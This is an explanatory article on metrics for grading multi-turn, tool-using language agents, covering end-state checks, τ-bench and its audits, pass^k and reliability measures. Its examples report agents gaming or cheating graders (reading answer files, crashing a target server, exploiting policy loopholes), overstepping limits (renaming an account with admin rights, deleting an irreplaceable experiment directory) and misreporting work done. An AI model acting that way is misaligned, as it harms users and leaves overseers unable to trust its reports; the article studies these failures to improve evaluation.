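# Evaluation metrics for tool-using language agents in multi-turn environments

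## What an agent run is and what can be scored in it

A language agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act as well as write. It acts through tools, which are named functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. An agent at an airline's service desk, for example, can use tools to look up a booking, cancel it and refund the customer. Developers and buyers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a grader. The grader is the program, model or person that scores each attempt.

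The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold in many papers. It sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with given arguments. The harness runs the call against the environment, which is whatever the agent's actions can change, such as a database or a file system. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the agent stops, the user leaves or the harness reaches a limit. One complete attempt is a run, and the ordered record of its messages, calls and results is the trajectory. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the trajectory as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, x_T, where x is the state of the agent and environment, a is an action and o is the result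 the agent observes.

A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an extreme case involving the company's own model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. It scored 95% after staff fixed faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive harness.

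### Why many turns are harder to grade

Grading a single answer mostly means comparing one text with a reference. In a run of thirty steps, the agent makes thirty decisions, and each can change the conditions for the next. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that agents need their own evaluation methods because the many model calls in a run share state and because agents work in changing environments.

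Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where that shared state caused the problem. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting for a colleague is reasonable at any one of those turns, but the fault was in the state that the agent's earlier actions had left.

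Errors also compound. In the textbook model, each step has the same independent chance ε of a mistake, so a run of n steps has no mistakes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that probability is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that real curves fall both above and below the one this model predicts.

Step-by-step labels show that an agent is much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If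 those mistakes were independent, about 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length of the software runs, would contain none. With the clustering, about 43% would. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a rough estimate that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on which of three benchmarks is used, come from agents repeating their own earlier mistakes.

Many of these failures can't be seen in the last step of a run. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, that step looked correct on its own.

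Scoring is also difficult because a task seldom has one right route. *Capable but Unreliable (2026)* compared the tools in each run with the usual set for that task, meaning the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. It measured overlap as the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.665 where a model solved a task in all three of its runs and 0.525 where it failed all three. Greater overlap was therefore associated with success, but a grader that required the usual set would fail many good runs. Anthropic found checks for a fixed sequence of calls too rigid for this reason, and advises grading what the agent produced.

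### End state, trajectory and resources

Wang and colleagues define a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the condition the outcome must meet, I is the set of things that must stay true, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is the budget. A grader can check G from the end state alone, but it needs the trajectory to check A and any part of I that applies during the run. It needs a count of the resources the run used to check B.

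The end state is the state of the environment when the run is over, regardless of what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks the database is therefore hard to mislead with a false claim of success.

A score based only on the outcome also leaves out what happened during the run. In one run collected by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which were necessary for the task and three quarters of which were irreversible.

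The resources a run uses include turns, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and time. These are easy to count but harder to interpret, because a long run may reflect the agent's errors more than the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

An invented run shows how the three can disagree. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund the fare. The airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. The agent makes six calls:

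1. It looks up the customer.
2. It looks up the booking.
3. It tries to cancel, but mistypes the booking number, and the system rejects the call.
4. It cancels with the right number, and the system accepts.
5. It issues the refund, and the system accepts.
6. It looks up the booking again.

The agent never asks for confirmation. The final database is correct because the flight is cancelled, the refund is recorded, and no other record has changed. The shortest valid sequence has four calls (1, 2, 4 and 5), with a request for confirmation before the cancellation. That request is a message to the customer, so it doesn't count as a call.

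The run is a complete success if judged by its end state, but the trajectory contains one invalid call and two database changes that the customer never confirmed. The agent also made 50% more calls than it needed, although the sixth was a sensible check on its own work. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the agent completed the task but did not achieve "policy-compliant completion". The success was also partly luck, because if the mistyped number had belonged to another passenger, the system might have accepted the third call, which would have made the end state wrong.

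### When a score is evidence of competence

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity holds when the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. Together they form a chain:

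capability ⇔ task solved ⇔ run passed

People use a score to infer whether an agent has a skill, but the task or the grader can make that inference wrong. An agent can solve a task without the skill. This was possible in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which at one time left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them. An agent with the skill can also fail because the task is impossible. A grader can pass faulty work, as KernelBench's did because it varied the values of the inputs to the agent's code but not their shapes or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 31 percentage points. A grader can also reject correct work. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the section on the Chrome browser and lowered one agent's score there by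 28 points.

Such faults were common in the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

Taken strictly, "if and only if" is too strong a condition for a single run. The same model behaves differently from one run to the next, and an agent that has the skill will still sometimes fail by chance. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) require only that the capability remain necessary for success, which is the half of the condition that matters for judging whether a high score is genuine.

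Comparing what the agent did with what the grader decided gives four possibilities, here with examples from the airline desk.

| | Grader passes the run | Grader fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent did the task properly** | True pass: the agent gets a yes, cancels and refunds | False fail: the agent does the same, but the grader rejects the wording of a note |
| **Agent did not do the task properly** | False pass: the six-call run, if the grader reads only the database | True fail: the agent cancels the wrong flight |

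What counts as "properly" depends on how the job is defined. The six-call run is a false pass because the policy made confirmation part of the job. An airline that cared only about the refund could call it a true pass. Designers have to decide which definition to use before they write the grader, because they can't determine it by checking the database.

How often these errors occur is only partly known, because finding false fails requires rereading failed runs and finding false passes requires rereading successful ones. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reread 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected a valid result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One such task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had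 no battery. These are not false fails, since the agent did not complete the task, but they still count against the agent. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) therefore requires that an agent can actually reach the reference end state from the starting state and the user's instructions. The audit sampled no passed runs, so it gives no rate of false passes.

### Exploitation and solutions nobody foresaw

Behind the passes and fails are four kinds of behaviour:

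- Incompetence: the agent cancels the wrong flight.
- Honest success: the agent asks, gets a yes, cancels and refunds.
- Exploitation: the agent finds the grader's reference file and copies the expected records into the database.
- A legitimate solution that the designers did not foresee: the policy forbids changing a cheap ticket but allows an upgrade, so the agent upgrades the ticket and then changes it.

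A simple grader will probably fail the first and pass the second. It may well pass the third and fail the fourth, when it should do the opposite.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), offer a definition in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that helps to separate the last two. They say an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task was for. In CAISI's logs, the lower bounds on successes due to cheating ranged from 0.1% for one kind of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target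 server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Exploitation in this sense does not depend on whether the agent broke a rule. Shao and colleagues describe a task whose best solution, a sorting network with 60 comparators, was already public. The agent wrote out the published network and received full marks, with no sign in the trajectory of any search of its own. No rule forbade this, but the score was not evidence that the agent could discover such a network. An answer file does not invalidate a run if the agent could have opened it but never used it. Exploitation happens in a particular run, so showing that a benchmark can be passed without doing the tasks does not show that any given run exploited it.

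The upgraded ticket is a real case from November 2025. On τ2-bench, the successor of τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 handled customers who wanted to change basic economy flights, which the policy forbids. The expected response was a refusal. The model instead relied on two other rules in the policy, which let every passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "legitimate", but grants that in other contexts such cleverness could count as reward hacking, another name for exploitation. Anthropic's system card for the model is less approving. It refers to loopholes and to a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy, and it describes a second workaround, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

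Both descriptions come from the company that sells the model, and both can be right, because the model could have exploited either the benchmark or the airline's policy. It did not exploit the benchmark, since its solution lowered its score. Whether it exploited the policy depends on the rule's purpose. If the airline wanted to be paid for flexibility, a customer who buys the upgrade has paid for it. If the airline wanted no changes to such tickets at all, the model evaded the rule, more clearly in cases where it moved the passenger back to the cheap cabin afterwards. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification.

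On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic fixed these loopholes and other faults in the tasks' set-up and grading, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet scored 77.4%, a difference of about ten points that the original tasks had hidden.

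## τ-bench and the final state of the database

The invented run at the airline desk resembles a task from τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) grades each run by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct run would have left. Several groups have since audited the tasks, and their findings show how this kind of grading goes wrong.

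### How a run works

τ-bench simulates an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can't open the database itself. It reads and changes records through tools, which are short Python functions. The shop has 15 tools, 7 of which can change records, and the airline has 13, 6 of which can.

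The agent also receives a policy document with the company's rules. The tools enforce some of these rules. For example, a call returns an error if it names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters.

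Another language model plays the customer; Yao and colleagues used GPT-4. It gets a private instruction about who the customer is and what they want, and it sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The customer's request stays the same across runs, but the wording varies. A run ends when the customer model sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

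In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. Her instructions are to take whichever option saves more money and to ask how much each would save. They also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". To be correct, the agent must return the bottle and tell her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

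### The reward

Each run earns a reward of 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one produced by the changes that the task's writers listed as correct. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every string they listed, here "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of the two factors, so an agent that returns the bottle but gets one amount wrong scores 0, the same as an agent that never replies.

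An agent can earn this reward by different routes because reading a database doesn't change it. One agent may look up the order first and another the customer's profile, and their conversations may differ completely, but both pass if they make the required changes and mention the required amounts. The comparison also covers the whole database, so an agent that returns the bottle and then cancels another customer's order fails.

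τ-bench can let conversations vary because each task has only one correct final database. If Mei Davis's instruction left the refund method open, the customer model might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and two correct runs would end in different databases. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task on which it had little or no success. They reworded instructions until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They acknowledge that tuning on one model's runs may have biased the tasks.

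The paper also acknowledges that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success, because an agent could earn it while skipping the required confirmation, as in the six-call run. Calling it necessary assumes that the expected database is the only correct one, which turned out to be false for many tasks.

### From 2024 to τ³-bench

The best agent in the original paper used GPT-4o and solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o was also inconsistent. The estimated chance that it would solve a retail task in all of eight runs (pass^8) was below 25%.

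Yao and colleagues then removed the policy document to see how much of each score came from following rules. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, which suggests it had solved most of them by common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, its score fell by 22.4 points to 10.8%. A good shop score was therefore weak evidence that an agent could follow a company's policy, even when every pass was genuine.

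In *τ²-Bench*, which Sierra published in June 2025, Barres and Dong (2025) added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through some of the steps. They generated the tasks programmatically from small components whose results a program can also verify. They also tied the simulated customer's behaviour to its tools and to what it can observe. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone.

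Some models have since come close to the maximum score on τ²-bench. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a corrected version of the benchmark, from *A Matter of TASTE*.

| Agent | Model playing the customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 88% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 92% | 55% |
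| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 58% | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 67% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 81% |

A τ²-bench score depends heavily on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on retail tasks with one customer model and 69% with the other, although the agent, tasks and grader stayed the same. Changing the customer model raised DeepSeek's telecom score by 27 points. Comparing two agents' scores therefore means little unless both agents served the same customer model.

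Published scores may also come from different graders. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success on the airline and retail tasks as passing both the database check and a check that the agent communicated the required information. According to *A Matter of TASTE*, the main reward for most tasks excludes the communication check, and the paper's own scores use only the database check.

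The same researchers built a harder set of tasks, τᶜ-bench, for the same three domains. They sampled new sequences of tool calls and wrote a task around each. Then they made the customers vaguer and less cooperative and added decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the desired route. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82%, 87% and 94% on the old tasks to 56%, 55% and 61% on the new ones. The researchers suggest that its high scores reflected a saturated benchmark rather than robust ability. That seems right, since the drop shows that the old tasks had become easy for this model. But harder tasks would lower almost any agent's score, so the drop doesn't show that the model's passes on the old tasks were false.

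Sierra released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. It has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026). The new domain is a bank whose policies and procedures are spread over 698 documents, and the agent learns of some tools only by reading these documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that the best model at release, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. It reached only 40% when the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty.

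τ³-bench also tests agents that speak. In clean audio, voice agents solved 31% to 51% of tasks, compared with about 54% for text models that did not reason before answering and about 85% for text models that did. Background noise, poor connections and interruptions brought the voice agents down to between 26% and 38%. A common cause was a single misheard letter in a name or email address, after which the agent could not verify the customer and everything that followed failed.

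These are launch figures, and newer models have come out since. The release also corrected many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, using fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others. A higher score on the newer version may therefore reflect the corrected tasks as well as a better agent.

### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues built an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. They trace this to tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see the fare rules and refuse, so the expected database is the unchanged one. These tasks also had no text that the reply had to contain. An agent that does nothing therefore gets r_action = 1 because the database has not changed, and r_output = 1 because no text was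 required.

This agent scored 38%, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%. The agent would compare even better on measures of consistency, because it passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that prints all the data, which passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It doesn't change the database, so it passes every task the other agent does. It also passes tasks where the customer only wants information, because the required text is bound to appear in its output. This gained it one more of the 50 airline tasks and about four more of the 115 shop tasks.

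Neither agent shows that GPT-4o or any other model got its score this way. Forbidden requests do test an agent that tries to be helpful. GPT-4o without the policy scored 10.8% on the airline tasks, far below what an agent would get by doing nothing, presumably because it granted forbidden requests. The 38% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much of a score could be unearned than as the amount by which any particular score is inflated.

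The danger of passing through inaction is greater with weak agents, which may leave the database unchanged because they are confused. An agent that refuses after checking the fare rules gets the same score as one that gives up after its first failed lookup. There is a hint of this in the 2024 results. The strongest models all did worse on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks, as expected, since the airline rules are more complicated. But Mixtral 8x22B did better on the airline tasks (31.6%, against 17.7% on retail), as did Gemini 1.5 Flash (26.0%, against 17.4%). Passing through inaction would produce that pattern, though only reading the trajectories could confirm it.

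Zhu and colleagues recommend making the expected state complex enough that trivial behaviour can't match it, and making required answers too complex to guess. They also recommend that text searches of the reply not reward an agent for listing every possible answer, and that benchmark authors publish the score of a do-nothing agent beside the others. This last change is the easiest because it needs no new tasks. A reader who saw the do-nothing agent's 38% next to GPT-4o's 35.2% would have known at once that something was wrong.

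Forbidden requests are worth keeping in the benchmark because real customers make them. As evidence of a refusal, the benchmark could require the agent to state the applicable rule in its reply or record the refusal in the database. Either requirement would distinguish a considered refusal from silence, although an agent could still give the right reason by luck.

### Failing with the right answer

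Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton offers a separate version with only the other 26 tasks.

These defects can raise scores as well as lower them. The best agent on Princeton's list for the original set solved 58.8% of the tasks. The 26 sound tasks make up 52% of the set, so at least 6.8 points of that score came from tasks with known problems, even if the agent solved every sound task every time. Some of those passes may be deserved, because an ambiguous task can still have a correct answer key, but where the key is wrong, an agent passes only by reproducing the error in it.

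Earlier checks had missed much of this. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline runs for each of four ways of simulating the customer. They blamed the agent for 88% to 98% of the failures and the simulated customer for 2% to 4%. A reader who assumes the answer key is correct will naturally blame the agent when its result differs from the key. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for having correct answer keys and solvable tasks, citing the original paper's account of how both were verified.

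The number of bad tasks depends on what counts as a defect. *A Matter of TASTE* compared τ²-bench with Amazon's corrected version and counted a task as invalid if the correction changed an expected action or substantially rewrote the instruction. By that standard, 8 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of 86 retail tasks were invalid. Estimates of the share of bad airline tasks range from 16% to 48%, though they refer to different versions of the benchmark. Even 16% is larger than many of the score gaps between models compared on such benchmarks.

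A defensible run can also fail even when the answer key follows from the task writers' reading of the policy, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 and the unchangeable tickets. The expected database was the untouched one, so the model's upgrade set r_action to 0, regardless of what the customer or the airline would have thought of the result. The reward can't show whether the upgrade was legitimate or a loophole, because the grader compares only database records, which don't include the rule's purpose.

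Yao and colleagues introduce τ-bench with an example that makes the line even harder to draw. A customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent notices that she booked it less than 24 hours ago and may still cancel, so it offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Yao and colleagues present this as the right response, but Anthropic's system card describes cancelling and rebooking as one of Opus 4.5's workarounds. The cases may differ, since the customer in the original example had a clear right to cancel and her instruction told her to ask for a rebooking. But the agent doesn't see that instruction, and it can't tell from the policy text alone which ways around a prohibition the task's author had in mind. Anthropic's clearer wording provided that information.

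### Partial credit

A reward of 0 or 1 can't distinguish an agent that made four of five required changes from one that made none. AgentBoard, a benchmark by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), addresses this with a measure called the progress rate. Where a task has K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

progress(t) = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

Here sᵢ is the state after step i, and f(sᵢ, gₖ) is 1 if that state meets subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. The measure is the largest share of subgoals met in any one state.

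Suppose a customer wants a flight cancelled and the fare refunded, and the agent cancels the flight but doesn't issue the refund. If each request counts as one subgoal, the agent's progress rate is 50%, while its τ-bench reward is 0. The progress rate is more informative about weak agents, most of which would score close to zero if only complete success counted. It also helps developers see where runs fail.

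The score can be a badly misleading measure of whether the agent completed the task. The customer in this example has lost her flight and her money, so she would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. Because the score is a maximum, later damage doesn't lower it. An agent that cancels the flight, refunds the fare and then wrongly reinstates the booking keeps its 100%, whereas a final-state check would fail that run because the final state is wrong.

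### ThinkingBox-Bench and side effects

ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft released in 2026, takes the opposite approach to partial credit. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the verdict on a run as the product of all its checks:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

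Each check is scored 0 or 1 and can examine the final state, the side effects of the run (all the changes it made to the records, whether or not the customer wanted them) and, where necessary, the agent's last message. The scores are multiplied together, so an agent that passes four of five checks gets 0 for the task, whereas an average would give it 80%.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a failure that the benchmark should catch. A traveller asks for a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent takes the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. The conversation reads like a success, but the field for special requests is still empty. The run fails because the task requires the preference to appear on the booking and the support ticket to be marked as solved with the right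 resolution.

The ticket is useful because it has to change, so an agent that does nothing fails the quiet-room task. Such an agent would also fail a task with a forbidden request if it had to close the ticket as refused.

τ-bench would also have caught the empty field. Li and colleagues credit τ-bench with only partial support for checking side effects, but its comparison covers the entire database, and Zhu and colleagues gave it full marks for covering irrelevant records as well as relevant ones. The central check in Microsoft's published quiet-room test works in much the same way. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the final database and compares it with the fingerprint of the expected one.

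Comparing whole databases can fail a correct run when a field holds free text. The expected special request is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that wrote "Quiet room, not near the elevator or ice machine" would have served the traveller equally well, but the run would fail because the fingerprints would differ, unless the software standardises the wording first. Checks on individual fields can be more forgiving, but they may miss damage elsewhere. A designer has to choose which error to risk, and the right choice probably differs from field to field.

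Some requirements leave no record in the database. In the quiet-room task, for example, the agent must tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the request. Microsoft checks this with a language model, which answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the reply. Thirty of the 507 tasks have checks of this kind on the final message. In the other 477, a run would still pass even if the agent made all the right changes and then told the customer something false.

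Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed about a third of the time, with an average success rate of 66.5% over 20 runs of every task. GPT-5.4 followed with 65.4%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, which is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a general ranking of models. Success also varied sharply by domain. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of the retail runs and 8.3% of the insurance runs.

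Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their most visible fault. On average, 79.9% involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover, and sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent changed a record successfully but left it in the wrong state. A grader that checked only whether tools accepted the agent's calls would miss these errors. The categories describe what appears in the trajectory and don't establish why the agent failed.

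Microsoft has published two different scores for some models on these 507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% in the company's article and 32.1% in the paper, each from 20 runs per task. With about 10,000 runs behind each figure, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the model's settings, the harness or the tasks must have changed between the two measurements. A final-state check makes the verdict on a single run repeatable, but the overall score can still shift when any of these change.

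Li and colleagues also used the verdicts to train models, an application that *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) also addresses. Training raised the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains in all five domains. This is good evidence that the model got better at satisfying the checks, and probably at the work too, since most of the checks require specific changes to specific records. But training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including behavior that the grader rewards by mistake. On τ-bench's original airline tasks, a model that did nothing would have been rewarded 38% of the time.

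## The Princeton reliability metrics and repeated runs

A final-state check scores one run, but an agent that passes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report pass@k and pass^k. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer runs tests on five versions of a function. An airline's customer gets only one attempt, so pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is more relevant there.

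### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed. The unbiased estimators for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or 0 if b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

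With 6 successes in 8 runs, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four runs. Of these, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a success and pass@4 is 1.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky sample raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The estimator based on groups is unbiased because the probability that all four runs in any given group of independent runs succeed is exactly the quantity being estimated. It needs at least k runs and can still be noisy with only eight.

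Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. If agent A solves the same half of the tasks on every run, and agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run, both average 50%. But pass^4 is 0.5 for A and 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, for B, while pass@4 is 0.5 for A and 0.94 for B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an operator can give an agent like A the tasks it handles and send the others to people. This doesn't work for B, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

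If an agent's average success rate is p, its pass^k must be between pᵏ and p. It equals pᵏ when all tasks are equally hard for the agent and p when the agent either always solves or always fails any given task, and real agents fall between these two cases.

### Current gaps on E-Bench

In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each model attempted every task three times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the database. A run passed only if its changes to the database exactly matched the expected ones. The average task required changing about 25 rows, so omitting one song or meeting guest could make a run fail.

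| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 33.5 |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 28.2 |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 74.3% | 26.6% | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 36.2 |

With three runs per task, these figures imply that Kimi-K3 solved 190 tasks three times, 52 twice, 41 once and 40 never. Its results therefore varied between runs on 93 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher average than Grok-4.5 but a lower pass^3, so the better choice between them depends on whether a failed run can be repeated.

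Zheng and colleagues also let the agents write programs that call the tools, which helps with long lists of similar operations. With programs, Opus 4.8 reached a pass^3 of 68.7%, the highest of any model. For MiniMax-M3, pass@3 rose from 62.9% to 74.7% while pass^3 rose only from 20.1% to 21.1%, so programs mostly increased the number of tasks it solved in some runs but not all. The size of these gains is uncertain because the results with and without programs may not cover the same tasks. The paper describes the tasks as unchanged, but for nine of the eleven models, the pass@3 and pass^3 figures with programs correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284, not 323.

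Some of the inconsistency may come from the tasks. Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of three strong models, with full access to the database, reproduced the expected changes. That should remove most wrong answer keys, but an ambiguous request could still pass and make a competent agent look unreliable. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because Tencent has kept the tasks private to prevent training on them.

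### The twelve metrics

pass^k mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that reliably fails scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of runs that succeed. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

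| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate |
| Consistency | Action types | 1 − average divergence between runs in how often each action occurs |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 − average edit distance between runs, as a share of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and calls |
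| Robustness | Faults | min(accuracy with tool failures / normal accuracy, 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | min(accuracy with altered formats and tool interfaces / normal accuracy, 1) |
| Robustness | Prompt | min(accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, 1) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
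| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The formula divides the variance of the results, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 1/4, and subtracts the quotient from 1. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. Agent A scores 1. Agent B's true success rate of one half corresponds to a score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance, so its measured score would average 0.2.

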